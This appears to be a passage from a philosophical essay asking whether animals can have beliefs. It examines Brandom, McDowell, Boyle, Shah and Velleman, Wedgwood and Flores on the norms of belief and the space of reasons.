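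It is also unclear whether a commitment is an ought or only a standard of success, like the one a weak heart fails to meet. Brandom compares commitment and entitlement to obligation and permission, which treats commitment as an ought. Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, argues that this comparison can't be right and doubts that commitment is a normative notion at all. One difficulty is that you are normally permitted to do whatever you are obliged to do, whereas the gambler is committed to the ace without being entitled to it. Brandom could perhaps reply that a promise can also bind me to do something I have no right to do, as when I promise to sell you my neighbour's car.

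The doubt matters for animals because, if commitment depends only on what follows from what one accepts, a creature might have commitments without being answerable to anybody. The dog at the oak takes the cat to be up there. It follows from this that the cat is not in the maple, whether or not anyone can hold the dog to it.

### What Brandom says about animals

In *A Social Route from Reasoning to Representing*, Brandom distinguishes sentience from sapience. Sentience is awareness in the sense of being awake, which people share with cats. Sapience is understanding. Thermostats and land mines respond reliably to things without being sentient. A parrot that says "That's red" is sentient, but Brandom doesn't think this brings its utterance any closer to being a report.

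"Claiming and believing are two sides of one coin," says Brandom. He means that we can't make sense of either activity without the other, though he adds that people needn't assert everything they believe, or believe everything they assert. He goes further in a passage from *Making It Explicit* that Griffin quotes, saying that the contents of the beliefs and desires that explain action "presuppose assertional-inferential proprieties, and hence linguistic social practices". By "proprieties" he means standards for making claims and drawing inferences correctly. On this view, beliefs and desires can explain the dog's barking up the oak only if the dog has a belief whose content depends on a linguistic practice that no dog takes part in.

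Other passages are milder. Early in *Making It Explicit*, Brandom says he is concerned with "the fanciest sort of intentionality", where intentionality means being about something, and is looking for sufficient conditions for a practice to be linguistic. Griffin finds this description too modest, since most of the book sets out necessary conditions and extends them to perception and action. He is also suspicious of "discursive intentionality", Brandom's phrase for the kind that involves concepts. It sounds as if it covers only creatures that can talk about their beliefs, but Brandom uses it for every creature that has beliefs. Brandom thinks these are the same creatures, and Griffin objects that he has to show this.

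Brandom lets us say that the dog thinks the cat is in the oak, but he treats the dog's intentionality as derivative, because it depends on the intentionality of the people who interpret the dog. As scorekeepers, these people can treat the dog's behaviour as if it came from commitments like their own. The resulting explanation may be useful, and even the best they have. But the commitment to the cat's being in the oak belongs to a practice in which only the people take part.

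Griffin thinks Brandom has no good argument for making language a condition of belief. He grants that giving and asking for reasons is enough to give a state content that can serve as a premise or a conclusion, but he denies that it is necessary. He says that Brandom sometimes acknowledges the gap between these two claims without closing it. Someone could accept that a state's content is its role in inference and still hold that animals make inferences. A dog that takes a rabbit to be in one of two burrows and finds the first one empty might infer that it is in the second. Language would allow the dog many more inferences, but Griffin asks whether the dog has to be able to handle "all" and "some" before it can believe anything about where a rabbit is, and he suspects that many people would struggle with that test.

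He adds that very experienced hunters often can't explain what they are doing. This point is weaker, because Brandom asks for know-how, not theory. A hunter who says "It went that way" and can't say how he knows has still made a claim, and his companions will hold him to it if they find no tracks. The dog with the two burrows is a harder case for Brandom, who has to say that its move from the first burrow to the second isn't an inference, because nobody could hold the dog to it. That makes sense if an inference is something one can be asked to defend, but Griffin disputes that view of inference.

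Perhaps some animals do hold one another to commitments. Griffin describes a study by the biologist James Gould, who trained honeybees to collect food from a platform in the middle of a lake. When these bees danced at the hive to show where the food was, no others flew out. When Gould moved the platform to the far shore, many bees followed the dances. One interpretation is that bees in the hive knew where the lake was and didn't believe that there was food in the middle of it. In Brandom's terms, they would have attributed a commitment to the dancers and declined to take it on themselves. Margaret Wray and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2008 and found that bees did not reject dances for food on a lake, but Griffin's case doesn't depend on the bees.

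Even if Gould had been right, the bees might have ignored the dance in the way one ignores a faulty gauge. The blog post *Keeping score of pragmatic inferentialism* asks Brandom for evidence that would show more than this, some observable hallmark of a group of animals keeping score. We could reasonably look for animals that treat a bad signaller differently afterwards, and for signallers that do something to restore their standing. Griffin points out that animals living in hierarchies keep track of one another's rank, and that experiments on what animals know about each other's minds can be read as showing scorekeeping about belief. But Brandom's condition requires animals to hold one another answerable, and a subordinate chimpanzee can keep track of what a dominant one has seen without doing that.

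Commitment may require more than being held answerable, though. *Making It Explicit* describes how an eighteenth-century Englishman joined the army by accepting a shilling from a recruiting officer. Unscrupulous recruiters disguised themselves, so a drinker who took the coin in a tavern could enlist without knowing it. His commitment came from how others were then entitled to treat him, whatever he had understood. If that were enough, a village could commit a parrot to a claim by deciding to hold it to its word. Brandom can avoid this result by insisting that only someone with the practical mastery he describes can make a claim, and the same requirement would apply to a language model that people chose to hold to its word. But then commitment depends on more than social status, which raises the question of whether a creature that nobody holds to anything could have that mastery.

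### Scorekeepers before there were beliefs

A child learns to make claims among people who already make them. Her parents treat her "It's raining" as a claim before she can defend it, and she gradually learns to defend it. The first scorekeepers had nobody to teach them in this way. If there were no beliefs before scorekeeping, creatures without beliefs must have started it.

Belief and scorekeeping might have developed together, as money and the practice of accepting it as payment could have. Nothing was money until people accepted it as payment, but they didn't need to have money to start doing so. However, the people who first accepted shells for grain wanted grain and expected others to take the shells, so they already had beliefs. Brandom needs a case where creatures without beliefs set up such a practice.

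Brandom can say that the early scorekeepers needed only practical attitudes, or ways of treating each other. Tom shows that he no longer credits Nadia with entitlement by ceasing to rely on her, and he doesn't also have to think, "Nadia lacks entitlement." But he might just be bored or cross with her, so Brandom still has to explain what makes Tom's behaviour count as withdrawing credit from her claim *about the rain*. If the explanation is Tom's dispositions to behave in certain ways, the problem of too many regularities comes back. Laurier argues that the practical attitudes are best seen as intentional but without conceptual content. They would be about Nadia and what she said, in a way that requires no concepts.

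Laurier thinks that Brandom could accept this and still hold that all non-conceptual intentionality is derivative. That is hard to maintain about the first scorekeepers, because their attitudes would have to derive their content from a practice that those attitudes were creating. If their content isn't derivative, some creatures could represent how things stand with one another before anyone made a claim. Brandom could still refuse to call these states beliefs, but he would have to give a reason other than their having no place in a practice of giving reasons, since that would only repeat his definition.

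Brandom makes a similar objection to Daniel Dennett, who holds, roughly, that a thing has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it is a good way to predict what it does. Dennett calls this way of predicting things the intentional stance. Brandom objects that taking a stance towards something is already an intentional act. If the dog's beliefs depend on an interpreter who attributes them, we still need to explain the interpreter's beliefs, and if those depend on a second interpreter, we need to explain the second interpreter's beliefs too.

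But Tom's attributing a commitment to Nadia looks like an intentional act as well. Brandom has a reply that Dennett's story about a lone interpreter and a dog lacks. The scorekeepers are inside the practice, and each of them both attributes commitments and has them attributed by others, so no one outside it has to supply the content. This removes the need for an endless series of interpreters, but it doesn't explain how the first attributions came to be about anything. If neither person's attributions have content to begin with, the two can't give each other content by exchanging them. If Brandom answers that attributing is basically a practical skill, Dennett can say the same about taking the intentional stance. Griffin points out that animals may even take that stance themselves, since some of them deceive others in ways that suggest they recognise what the others believe and want.

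Griffin also suspects a confusion in Brandom's argument, which often moves from what it takes to *ascribe* a state, or to make sense of it, to what it takes to *have* it. A dog can be hungry without having a language, even though only someone with a language can report that it is. Brandom would say that belief is more like debt than hunger. Owing money is entirely a matter of one's standing with other people, so nobody owes anything where nobody keeps accounts. That would justify the move from ascribing to having. The comparison with debt fits what happened to Nadia, who lost her entitlement when Tom mentioned the street cleaners. It fits less well with her looking out of the window to find out whether to take an umbrella, because she would have needed a belief about that even if Tom had been out.

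## McDowell on responding to reasons as such

John McDowell, Brandom's colleague at Pittsburgh, starts from cases like that of Nadia, who may be alone when she looks out of the window to decide whether she needs an umbrella. McDowell's *Mind and World* (1994) is about how what a person sees can give her a reason to believe something. He holds that a believer must be able to ask, on her own if need be, whether her reasons are good enough, whereas Brandom holds that she must answer to other people.

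McDowell takes the idea of a space of reasons from Sellars's "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind" (1956). Sellars argued that when we say someone knows something, we are placing them in the space of reasons, the space "of justifying and being able to justify what one says", rather than describing an event inside them. In one of his examples, John sells neckties and can tell green ones from blue ones by daylight. Then his shop gets electric lighting, which makes a blue tie look green, and he calls the tie green until a friend takes it outside. On Sellars's view, John knows that a tie is green only if his colour reports in that light are reliable and he recognises that they are.

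That is a grasp requirement for knowledge but not for belief, since John can fail to know that the tie is green and still believe it. McDowell goes further than Sellars's remark. He thinks that only a place in the space of reasons lets us understand how someone's free thinking can be about the world at all.

### How seeing can give a reason

McDowell thinks philosophers have swung between two bad accounts of experience. One, which Sellars called the Myth of the Given, treats experience as a bare impact on the senses that supports beliefs without involving any concepts. A bare impact could explain why Nadia believes that the street is wet, and it might excuse her if she were wrong, but it couldn't give her a reason. On the other account, which McDowell finds in Davidson, only beliefs can be reasons for beliefs, so nothing outside Nadia's beliefs rationally constrains them. McDowell calls this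 predicament "frictionless spinning in the void" (quoted in Sachs 2011, *The Shape of a Good Question*).

McDowell's solution is that Nadia's concepts are already involved when she sees. She sees that the street is wet and then believes that same thing, without first having to interpret a raw impression. *Agent and Person*, a study of McDowell's views on perception and action, stresses that she doesn't infer the belief from what she sees. Her experience only has to involve the same abilities that she would use in judging that the street is wet. It doesn't have to come with subtitles, as the critic Arthur Collins feared.

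McDowell holds that judging is an exercise of freedom. Nadia can step back from what she is inclined to think and ask whether the evidence supports it. If she remembers the street cleaners, she can hold off from concluding that it has rained. But McDowell accepts that experience can compel belief, and with the street in plain view she may be unable to doubt that it's wet.

People usually don't reflect on whether a reason is sufficient before acting on it. In "Conceptual Capacities in Perception" (2006), McDowell says they don't need to in order to act for that reason and respond to it as a reason: "It is enough that one could." Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher of skilled action, objected that McDowell turns all intelligent activity into detached rule-following, which he said is not how experts work. *Agent and Person* answers that McDowell had argued against that picture of rule-following for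 years, and that Dreyfus later admitted misreading him.

### What a fleeing animal lacks

McDowell defines rationality in the same paper as "responsiveness to reasons as such". The words "as such" matter because McDowell accepts that a gazelle running from a lion also responds to a reason, namely the danger. A person with the same inclination to run can also ask whether the danger is, here and now, a good enough reason for running, since the lion may be behind a fence. A gazelle might stay put too, if it had learned that lions behind fences do nothing. But McDowell thinks it can't treat its own inclination to run as something to be assessed.

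He then reserves the word "concept" for abilities that belong to rationality in this sense, and he calls this a stipulation. So training a pigeon to sort photographs with trees from photographs without them can't refute his claim that animals lack concepts. But the claim is also weaker than it seems, because it means only that animals can't step back, an ability that McDowell thinks people acquire along with language.

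In Lecture VI of *Mind and World*, McDowell borrows a distinction from the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer. Other animals live in an environment, a series of problems and opportunities set by their biological needs. People have a world, which means they can take an interest in how things are whether or not it bears on any need, as when Nadia wonders how old the oak is. McDowell denies that other animals have a world in this sense, or that they have experience in the demanding sense he takes from Kant, where experiencing something means already being in a position to judge.

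McDowell explicitly rejects the picture of animals as automata, however, and he takes their pain and fear to be real. *Diminished Rationality and the Space of Reasons* (Tumulty, 2008) collects later replies to critics in which he says that he "would not dream of suggesting" that a dog sees only patterns of colour and not objects. He holds that animals respond to objective reality. He thinks a cat is genuinely aware of its prey, and he is willing to call this awareness knowledge. On Tumulty's reading, we are entitled to attribute awareness to a cat, and not just a reliable disposition to pounce, because the cat leads a purposeful life of a kind suited to cats. The attribution is therefore not a loose extension of an account designed for people.

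McDowell therefore credits animals with much more than Davidson does, or than Brandom, who grants them only derivative intentionality. He can agree with the observers in Malcolm's example that the dog is aware of the oak and is wrong about the cat, provided they don't mean that the dog has *judged* anything.

It also limits what his argument can prove. The argument responds to a worry about how a mind that is free to decide what to believe can still answer to the world. As Tumulty explains, McDowell thinks that the worry doesn't arise for animals, since they lack that freedom, and that it would be inappropriate to apply his solution to them. So the solution shows at most that the dog lacks the sort of belief a person can reach by judging, not that it has no belief about the cat. For McDowell, the binding premise holds for the beliefs of creatures who can judge, and extending it to all belief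 requires a further argument.

Some philosophers who like McDowell's account of experience want to give animals a larger place in it. *Perception and Animal Minds* proposes that some animals take part in the space of reasons even though they can't justify what they believe or do. Temple (2017), in *Answering Dreyfus's Challenge*, recommends dropping McDowell and Brandom's view that only language users have concepts. Following the philosopher Elisabeth Camp, Temple counts a representation as a concept if its owner can systematically recombine it with others to solve problems, and treats thinking about one's own thoughts as a later achievement. Both proposals give up McDowell's stipulation, and he could reply that they are about something else. But there is no special reason to let his stipulation settle what a believer needs.

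### Second nature

McDowell's contrast can make reason look like something added to the natural world from outside. He rejects two responses to this thought. "Bald naturalism" tries to describe our responsiveness to reasons in terms of natural law, like the rest of nature. "Rampant platonism" treats the space of reasons as a separate realm that human beings somehow reach.

His alternative is second nature, an idea he finds in Aristotle's ethics. Nobody is born honest, but a child brought up well comes to see that a promise is a reason to turn up, and then she doesn't have to consult a rule. Her upbringing has made honesty part of her nature. McDowell thinks all responsiveness to reasons is like this. Children learn that a dark sky is a reason to take an umbrella and that a stopped clock is no reason to think it's three. They learn much of this with their first language, which he describes,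 in a passage Tumulty quotes, as "a store of historically accumulated wisdom about what is a reason for what". Growing up in this way is natural for human beings, so the result shouldn't seem mysterious.

Jerry Fodor, reviewing *Mind and World* in the London Review of Books, was not persuaded. He held that nature is all there is, and that everything that happens in it, including our being rational, consists of natural things conforming to natural laws. On this view, the nature of rationality is an empirical question as well as a philosophical one. McDowell would reply that Fodor has assumed the very point in dispute, that nature contains only what laws describe. This reply is fair, but it doesn't explain how an animal shaped by evolution came to have a second nature of this sort. A sheepdog also acquires new ways of behaving through training, so the child must differ from it in what she acquires,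 and "second nature" names only the way she acquires it.

McDowell deliberately says little about the steps in between. Dreyfus challenged philosophers to explain how our conceptual capacities grow out of more basic ones that we share with infants and animals. Temple reports that McDowell rejected the challenge. He accepts that there are good questions about evolution here, but he thinks that explaining how to produce creatures who respond to reasons would not reassure someone who doubts that such creatures are possible. He compares giving such an explanation to answering Zeno's arguments against motion by walking across the room.

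McDowell could stop there if the only question were whether reason is supernatural, but working out which creatures have beliefs requires knowing more about the steps by which a child becomes a thinker. In *Training, Transformation and Education*, Bakhurst (2015) discusses McDowell's claim that people start life as "mere animals" and become thinkers and agents mainly by learning a language. Bakhurst says that, on the usual account, a child at first conforms to correct practice without having any reason to, then comes to understand it better, and finally masters it. An eighteen-month-old who sees a ball roll under the sofa might go round the back to fetch it. She can't yet ask whether what she saw was good evidence, but it would be odd to say that she has no view about where the ball is.

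A person can also lose the ability to step back. Tumulty worries that McDowell's account commits us to saying that people with severely impaired reasoning don't really have minds, or human experience, contrary to what we ordinarily think. She suggests that someone who lives a human life among people who respond to reasons counts as being in the space of reasons, even if no longer at home there. She sees that this may also include members of other species, and calls it biting a bullet. Many dog owners will think that their dogs share their lives in this way.

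### Two species of one genus

In *Mind and World*, McDowell says that we share perceptual sensitivity to our surroundings with other animals, but that "we have it in a special form." The philosopher Matthew Boyle has developed this remark into a general theory. In *Essentially rational animals* (2011), he says that reason transforms all our main mental powers, rather than being one more power alongside perception, memory and desire, so human minds differ in kind from those of other animals. His epigraph is from Johann Gottfried Herder, the eighteenth-century philosopher, who thought the difference lay in the whole direction in which our powers develop, not in their level or in any added power.

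Boyle calls this a transformative view and opposes it to additive ones. On an additive view, a person has the same sort of perceptions and beliefs as a dog, plus an ability to inspect and correct them. That ability could in principle be removed without changing the rest, whereas Boyle thinks everything else would change too. He holds that human perception and desire are "distinct in species (although certainly the same in genus)" from those of other animals, and that the same goes for belief. Aristotle's biology supplies a model. An oak and a dog both feed themselves, but the dog has to notice food, want it and go after it, which makes its feeding a different kind of activity rather than the oak's kind with perception added.

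Christine Korsgaard holds a related view. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she says of a non-human animal that "its perceptions are its beliefs and its desires are its will." On her view, animals have beliefs, but they don't assess what they perceive before believing it. But a person is aware of her impulse to believe what she sees, so she has to decide whether the impulse is a good one. For Korsgaard, this awareness changes what believing is. Boyle emphasizes understanding, and in a passage that Melis and Monsó quote, he describes rational activity as involving "the subject's understanding why she acts as she does". Ordinarily, Nadia believes that it has rained *because* she takes the wet street to show it, rather than first finding herself with the belief and then looking for its cause.

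Boyle mainly argues that an additive view can't explain how reason and perception work together. Suppose Nadia's eyes give her just what they would give a dog, and she then applies reason to it. If perception only pushes her towards a belief, she can resist or give in, but she doesn't have the wet street in view as a reason. If perception already presents the street as wet, in a form she can weigh against what she remembers about the street cleaners, it was suited to reasoning all along. Boyle also argues that an additive view has trouble explaining what makes Nadia one subject and not an animal with a supervisor attached. He adapts both problems from Thomas Aquinas, who criticised the idea that a human being has an animal soul and a separate rational one.

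A defender of the additive view can accept that what Nadia sees is suited to reasoning but deny that this is because she is a reasoner. A footprint in the mud is good evidence for a detective, though it is no different from footprints that no detective will ever find. Boyle would reply that the detective still has to see the footprint, and that her seeing it is what we are trying to understand. That is right, but he needs to show that only a reasoner's way of seeing could supply what the detective uses, and the dilemma about Nadia doesn't show that. A dog might also see the street as wet, and differ from Nadia only in what it can do next.

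The claim that reason transforms perception also has a modest and a strong version, which Longworth (2023) distinguishes in *Review of Reason in Nature*, a discussion of a collection on McDowell that Boyle co-edited. The modest version is that nobody could fully understand human perception without understanding human reason. The much stronger version, which Boyle argues for, is that some of the same principles govern both. The modest version is easier to believe, but someone could accept it and still think that a person and a dog have beliefs in exactly the same sense.

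### Reasons that work only in some places

In *Making sense of animals*, Hurley argues that animals can have reasons of their own without anything like McDowell's conceptual capacities. A person who can reason about rank can usually reason in the same way about fruit, money or the height of buildings. Hurley imagines a monkey that can't. It has seen that A dominates B and that B dominates C, so it works out that A dominates C and uses this to decide whom to approach. But it can't use the same form of reasoning to work out that the first of three trees has more fruit than the third. Hurley claims only that such an animal, with "islands of practical rationality" and no continuous space of reasons, is possible.

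Besides the imaginary monkey, she cites experiments, discussed by Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson, in which rats were flexible in one respect and rigid in another. The rats went on approaching the place where food normally arrived even when approaching it stopped the food from coming. But they pressed a lever less once pressing no longer brought food, so their pressing depended on what it achieved, as an action done for a reason should. Then the experimenters made sugar unattractive by associating it with nausea. The rats at once became less inclined to approach the food, but they kept pressing the lever for it until they had come across the sugar again.

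Hurley holds that a reason is the animal's own only if the animal can separate its ends from its means and recombine them, so that it can try another route to the same goal. The animal must also be able to make mistakes. A thermostat doesn't meet this second condition, because nothing settles whether it is pursuing one temperature badly or another temperature well. Hurley thinks that a more complex system with an evolutionary history can meet it, since that history gives the system functions that it can fail to perform. She admits that she has no conclusive argument for this. But human reasoners face the same puzzle, as Brandom's problem about too many regularities showed, and the ability to generalise doesn't solve it for them.

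McDowell could accept much of this. He already allows that animals respond to reasons, and Hurley grants, for the sake of argument, that reasons for *belief* may require concepts. Her own distinction is close to his. An animal might realise that an action won't get it what it wants without being able to consider that its eyes might be misleading it. But she challenges the idea that a reason is mine only if I can step back from it. If that idea is wrong about action, it is hard to see why it should be right about belief. The rat presses the lever because of what it has learned about levers and food, and Heyes and Dickinson treat that information as a belief. Someone who accepts that the rat acts for a reason of its own, but denies that it believes anything about the lever, needs to explain what that reason consists in.

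### What people and dogs have in common

A woman and her dog watch a ball land in long grass. A minute later both walk straight to it. The obvious explanation for both is that they saw where it fell and remembered. If seeing and remembering are entirely different in kind in people and in dogs, we seem to need two explanations, and it begins to look like a coincidence that both searches succeed.

*Transformative Theories of Rationality*, a critique of views like Boyle's, sharpens this objection. It separates two things that perception does for rational animals like us: it puts us in a position to know about our surroundings, and it gives us something to reflect on. A dog may be unable to reflect on what it perceives, but that doesn't prevent it from knowing about its surroundings. The paper concludes that if a dog doesn't perceive in precisely the sense in which we do, it doesn't perceive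 at all. That result is unwelcome for McDowell, who insists that the cat really is aware of its prey.

Boyle replies that a shared genus is enough for one explanation to cover both searches, since the woman and the dog both literally perceive and remember. It doesn't follow that the woman has the same bare perceiving as the dog, with reason added. Similarly, an oak and a dog both stay alive by taking in nourishment, but that doesn't mean they feed in the same way.

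This removes the coincidence. But oaks and dogs also share much of their chemistry, and biologists explain a lot about both by studying how their cells break down sugar. Perception may be similar. Neuroscientists learn about human vision by recording from the brains of monkeys, which they could hardly do if reason had changed how vision works at every level. Boyle can say that these mechanisms make perceiving possible, and that reason transforms what the whole person does with them. McDowell similarly distinguishes what the frog's eye tells the frog's brain from what it tells the frog.

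That answer is coherent, but it leaves less for the difference in kind to explain. The genus explains why the woman finds the ball, and the shared mechanisms explain how she uses her eyes and memory to find it. The human species of belief is needed to explain why, if someone tells her that the ball she saw was one of three, she stops to ask which one she had been watching. If belief is the genus, then Malcolm's dog has a belief about the cat, and the ability to respond to reasons as such is a condition on having beliefs of the human kind.

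## Views on which belief has norms but needs no reflection

A philosopher can hold that norms are part of what belief is and still think that Malcolm's dog has a belief in the same sense as the people watching from the window. Shah and Velleman (2005) take this position in *Doxastic Deliberation*, though they argue from the act of asking oneself what to believe, which dogs presumably never do.

### The norm in the concept of belief

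The argument starts from a pattern in deliberation that Shah identified in earlier work, and that Shah and Velleman call transparency. If a president announces that another country is hiding weapons, you can decide whether to believe it only by considering whether it is true. But discovering that the country has no weapons doesn't settle whether to suppose, for the sake of argument, that it has some.

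Pascal's wager is not the exception it may seem to be, because accepting it doesn't make anyone believe in God. The wager is an argument that people should believe because of what they stand to gain. A person who accepts it still has to do something that might bring the belief about, such as going to church.

Shah and Velleman argue that the fact that beliefs respond to evidence isn't enough to explain transparency. Suppose a mother is convinced, largely out of hope, that her missing son is alive. If a belief has to respond to evidence and to nothing else, transparency is easy to explain, but her conviction isn't a belief. If a belief only has to respond to evidence to some extent, her conviction counts as one, but then someone who was deliberating could weigh the comfort of a belief against the evidence, and people can't do that.

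So they add a second ingredient, a standard of correctness. To think of a state as a belief is to think of it as regarding something as true, in a way that responds at least somewhat to evidence, and also to hold it to the standard that it is correct if and only if it is true. Anyone who asks whether to believe the president has already applied that standard, but the mother may never have asked herself whether to believe that her son is alive.

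This is an argument to the best explanation, but Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof (2019), in *The transparent failure of norms*, deny that a norm explains transparency at all. There is some reason to share their doubt, because people knowingly break norms they accept, as when someone eats a third slice of cake while thinking they ought not to. If truth were just a norm for belief, we might expect people sometimes to see that a claim is false and believe it anyway because it is pleasant. Shah and Velleman answer that nobody can genuinely apply a norm to an attitude while trying only to make the attitude fit a different norm. People seem able to do the equivalent with eating cake, so Shah and Velleman need to explain why they can't do it with belief. They also say that deliberating about whether to believe something involves intending to arrive at a belief just by answering the question whether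 it is true. That intention alone might explain why the deliberator looks only at the evidence.

Even if the argument works, it concerns people who use the concept of belief. Shah and Velleman say explicitly that toddlers and "lower animals" can have beliefs without the concept, and write that "They are believers unwittingly." They add that nobody's first beliefs could come from deliberation, because to deliberate you have to rely on some ways of finding things out and already believe that these ways tend to lead to the truth. You also need beliefs about such methods to have the concept of belief. On their account, a person therefore needs a fairly rich stock of beliefs before acquiring the concept, which Davidson holds is impossible. Davidson could reply that the beliefs and the concept arrive together, but he would need a reason to think that they must, and he gives none in his argument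 from surprise.

Shah and Velleman also have an answer to philosophers such as Korsgaard, who say that believing something involves a commitment to its truth. If that commitment consists in accepting a norm, toddlers don't make it. Shah and Velleman think that a state can be a belief "in the eyes of the universe" without the believer accepting the norm, which is necessary only for the state to be a belief "in one's own eyes".

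### Who applies the norm to the dog

When the neighbour at the window says, "He thinks that the cat went up that oak," it is the neighbour who holds the dog's state to the standard of truth. Shah and Velleman are expressivists about this part of the concept of belief. They think that to apply the standard is to adopt a policy towards the state, such as being ready to criticise it if it is false, rather than to describe a further fact about the dog.

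Their example is a philosopher who has long regarded a colleague as an adversary. The view has survived some chances to be proved wrong, and it spurs the philosopher to do better work. They think the facts about the philosopher's mind may not settle whether the view is a belief or a useful fantasy, and that the philosopher then has to decide whether to hold it to the standard of truth. The word "weed" works a little like this. To call a dandelion a weed is partly to describe it and partly to object to its growing there, and the word can apply without the dandelion having any view about this.

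However, the concept lets the neighbour hold a state to the standard of truth only if the state already responds to evidence to some extent. Shah and Velleman compare this condition to Davidson's principle of charity, on which interpreters should assume that a subject's beliefs are largely true. Their condition is weaker because it only rules out holding a subject to a standard that it has no disposition to meet. A sunflower fails the condition, whereas a dog that leaves the oak when it hears a yowl from the maple seems to meet it.

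On this view, the constitutive premise of the argument against animal belief is true of the concept of belief, but the binding premise is false, because only the person who attributes the belief has to grasp the norm. (Hernandez Flowerman thinks that a merely conceptual norm is still enough to rule out belief in language models.) The dandelion example also exposes a gap in this view, since a dandelion would be the same plant if gardeners had nothing against it. Shah and Velleman allow that the normative part of the concept matters less when psychologists explain behaviour by beliefs, and that psychologists then study only the state of regarding something as true in a way that responds to evidence. A critic can say that the dog is in that state, and that the norm is a judgment about the state, not part of it.

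### How to state the truth norm

Ralph Wedgwood holds that the norm is part of belief itself. In "The Aim of Belief" (2002), he says that beliefs don't literally aim at anything. He takes "belief aims at truth" as a metaphor, meaning that a belief is correct if and only if what is believed is true. Shah and Velleman read him as stating a fact about the essence of belief.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* explains that Wedgwood compares this norm to the rules that make a game what it is. The comparison fits animals poorly, because nobody plays chess without some idea that it has rules. A cat that pushes a bishop diagonally across the board hasn't made a move. If believing were like playing in this respect, belief would again require some grasp of its norm.

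In *Epistemic Teleology*, Wedgwood explores the idea that norms for belief rest on a kind of value found in believing what is true. A state can have or lack value without its owner knowing it, just as hay can be good for a horse that knows nothing about nutrition.

Much of the debate has been about norms that say what a person ought to do or may do. There are three obvious candidates, and Wei (2019) sets out the first two side by side:

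- One ought to believe *p* if and only if *p* is true.
- One may believe *p* if and only if *p* is true.
- One ought to believe *p* only if *p* is true.

Krister Bykvist and Anandi Hattiangadi attacked the first of these norms in "Does Thought Imply Ought?" (2007). It tells us to believe every truth, including the exact number of leaves on an oak, and nobody could manage that. Limiting the norm to truths that a person is able to consider might avoid this objection, but not their other one, which applies even to a short and simple sentence like "It is raining and nobody believes that it is." That sentence can be true, but it would become false if anyone believed it.

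Suppose the sentence is about a deserted stretch of ocean where it has just begun to rain and nobody believes it. The sentence is then true, so according to the first norm you ought to believe it. To believe it, you have to believe its first half, that it is raining there. But then somebody does believe that it is raining there, so the second half is false, which makes the whole sentence false, and the norm no longer requires you to believe it. Since you can never do what the norm requires in this case, Bykvist and Hattiangadi conclude that the norm is false, on the principle that a person can't be obliged to do what they can't do. Philosophers call such truths blindspots, a term from Roy Sorensen.

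Whiting argues in *Should I Believe the Truth?* that the objection depends on taking "correct" to be about what one ought to do. The second norm only permits belief. Under it, you may believe the sentence about the ocean, but you lose that permission as soon as you do, which is odd but doesn't require the impossible. Shah and Velleman also read correctness as permission, so that we may hold a belief if and only if it is correct. In *The Right Thing to Believe* (2013), Wedgwood defends a truth norm against Bykvist and Hattiangadi and extends it to partial belief, such as being fairly sure that it will rain.

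The third norm, "one ought to believe *p* only if *p* is true", avoids the objection but is easy to misread. "You ought to take an umbrella only if it is raining" means that nobody has to take one on a dry day, though anyone may. Read the same way, the norm allows people to believe falsehoods. To rule those out, we have to say that if *p* is false, one ought not to believe *p*.

*Belief norms and blindspots* defends a negative norm, which forbids false beliefs but doesn't require true ones. Take the sentence "It is raining on the ocean and nobody believes that it is." Even when this is true, the norm doesn't require you to believe it. If you do come to believe it, it becomes false and you break the norm. What the norm forbids can therefore depend on what you do, but the paper denies that this is a defect. A house rule against writing anything false on the kitchen blackboard has the same feature.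 "This board is blank" is true until someone writes it there, yet the rule is sensible.

The negative norm still explains why the dog has made a mistake about the oak, whereas someone who merely supposed that the cat was there would not have, and why finding out that a claim is false settles that one shouldn't believe it. It doesn't explain why someone who finds out that a claim is true should believe it, since one can obey the norm by believing nothing, as a stone does. Shah and Velleman derive this further requirement from deliberation, since anyone who asks whether to believe something is committed to believing it if that would be correct. The requirement therefore doesn't apply to a dog that never asks whether to believe something.

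Malcolm's dog also had good evidence for its false belief, so the truth norm and the norm of evidence seem to conflict. *Belief norms and blindspots* proposes that one is objective and the other subjective. On this view, the dog is objectively wrong about the cat but may have done as well as it could with what it saw. We can make both assessments without deciding whether the dog is able to assess its own beliefs.

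### Who can be reasoned with

Flores begins by asking why people should want a word for the states that truth norms apply to, which isn't explained by norms about when a belief is right. She follows the philosopher Edward Craig, who asked what the concept of knowledge is for and answered that it helps people pick out good informants. She proposes that the concept of belief helps us pick out attitudes that we can change by offering evidence, rather than by bullying people or playing on their feelings. This is her version of Sellars's space of reasons, without his demand that people be able to justify what they say.

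Flores argues that belief requires a capacity to revise the attitude rationally in response to evidence. Suppose you are deciding whether to argue with your uncle about vaccines. You would want to know whether he is in the mood to listen and likely to change his mind in that conversation. But the description "he believes that vaccines are dangerous" also has to be useful to other people, including those who meet him next year in a better mood, so it can't depend on the details of any one conversation. It isn't enough that he might change his mind by accident, because the revision has to be rational. But he need not be easy to persuade, since otherwise only open-minded people would have beliefs.

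Although this view explains belief by our interest in reasoning with each other, it no longer requires that you can talk to the believer, so dogs can have beliefs too. You can't tell a dog that the biscuit tin is empty, but you can show it. Flores mentions bees, which seem to update a map of their surroundings when other bees dance, as a sign that even quite simple animals can respond to evidence. By contrast, caterpillars that climb trees to find food only follow light, though they seem to know which way is up. When experimenters put a lamp at the bottom of the tree, the caterpillars climbed down to it and starved.

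She also excludes attitudes that depend only on associative learning, because this takes repeated experience, while a single piece of evidence can change a belief. This isn't a very good test, because associations can also form after one experience. A single bout of food poisoning can put a person off oysters for years, even if they know the oysters weren't to blame. The disgust differs from a belief because it survives this knowledge.

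It is also unclear how much of this comes from our interest in reasoning with others. The neighbour at the window wants to predict what the dog will do next, and isn't trying to change its mind. Flores agrees that we use the concept of belief to explain and predict behaviour, but she points out that we use the concept of desire for this too, so something else has to distinguish beliefs. Her reply is fair, but it doesn't show that the distinguishing feature must come from conversation, because a state that changes with the evidence also helps us predict behaviour in a different way from a desire.

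### Stubborn and deluded believers

Some psychiatric patients hold on to delusions despite what looks like overwhelming evidence against them. Flores counts these delusions as beliefs because a patient can have the capacity to respond to evidence while something else masks it, or stops it from working. Many patients have strange perceptual experiences that seem to support the delusion. Others are strongly motivated to keep it, sometimes because giving it up would mean realising that something had gone badly wrong with them. Flores thinks the capacity is still there because patients go to some trouble to avoid evidence against their delusions, which would be pointless if such evidence had no effect on them. Also, in successful cognitive behavioural therapy, patients respond to such evidence and give the delusion up.

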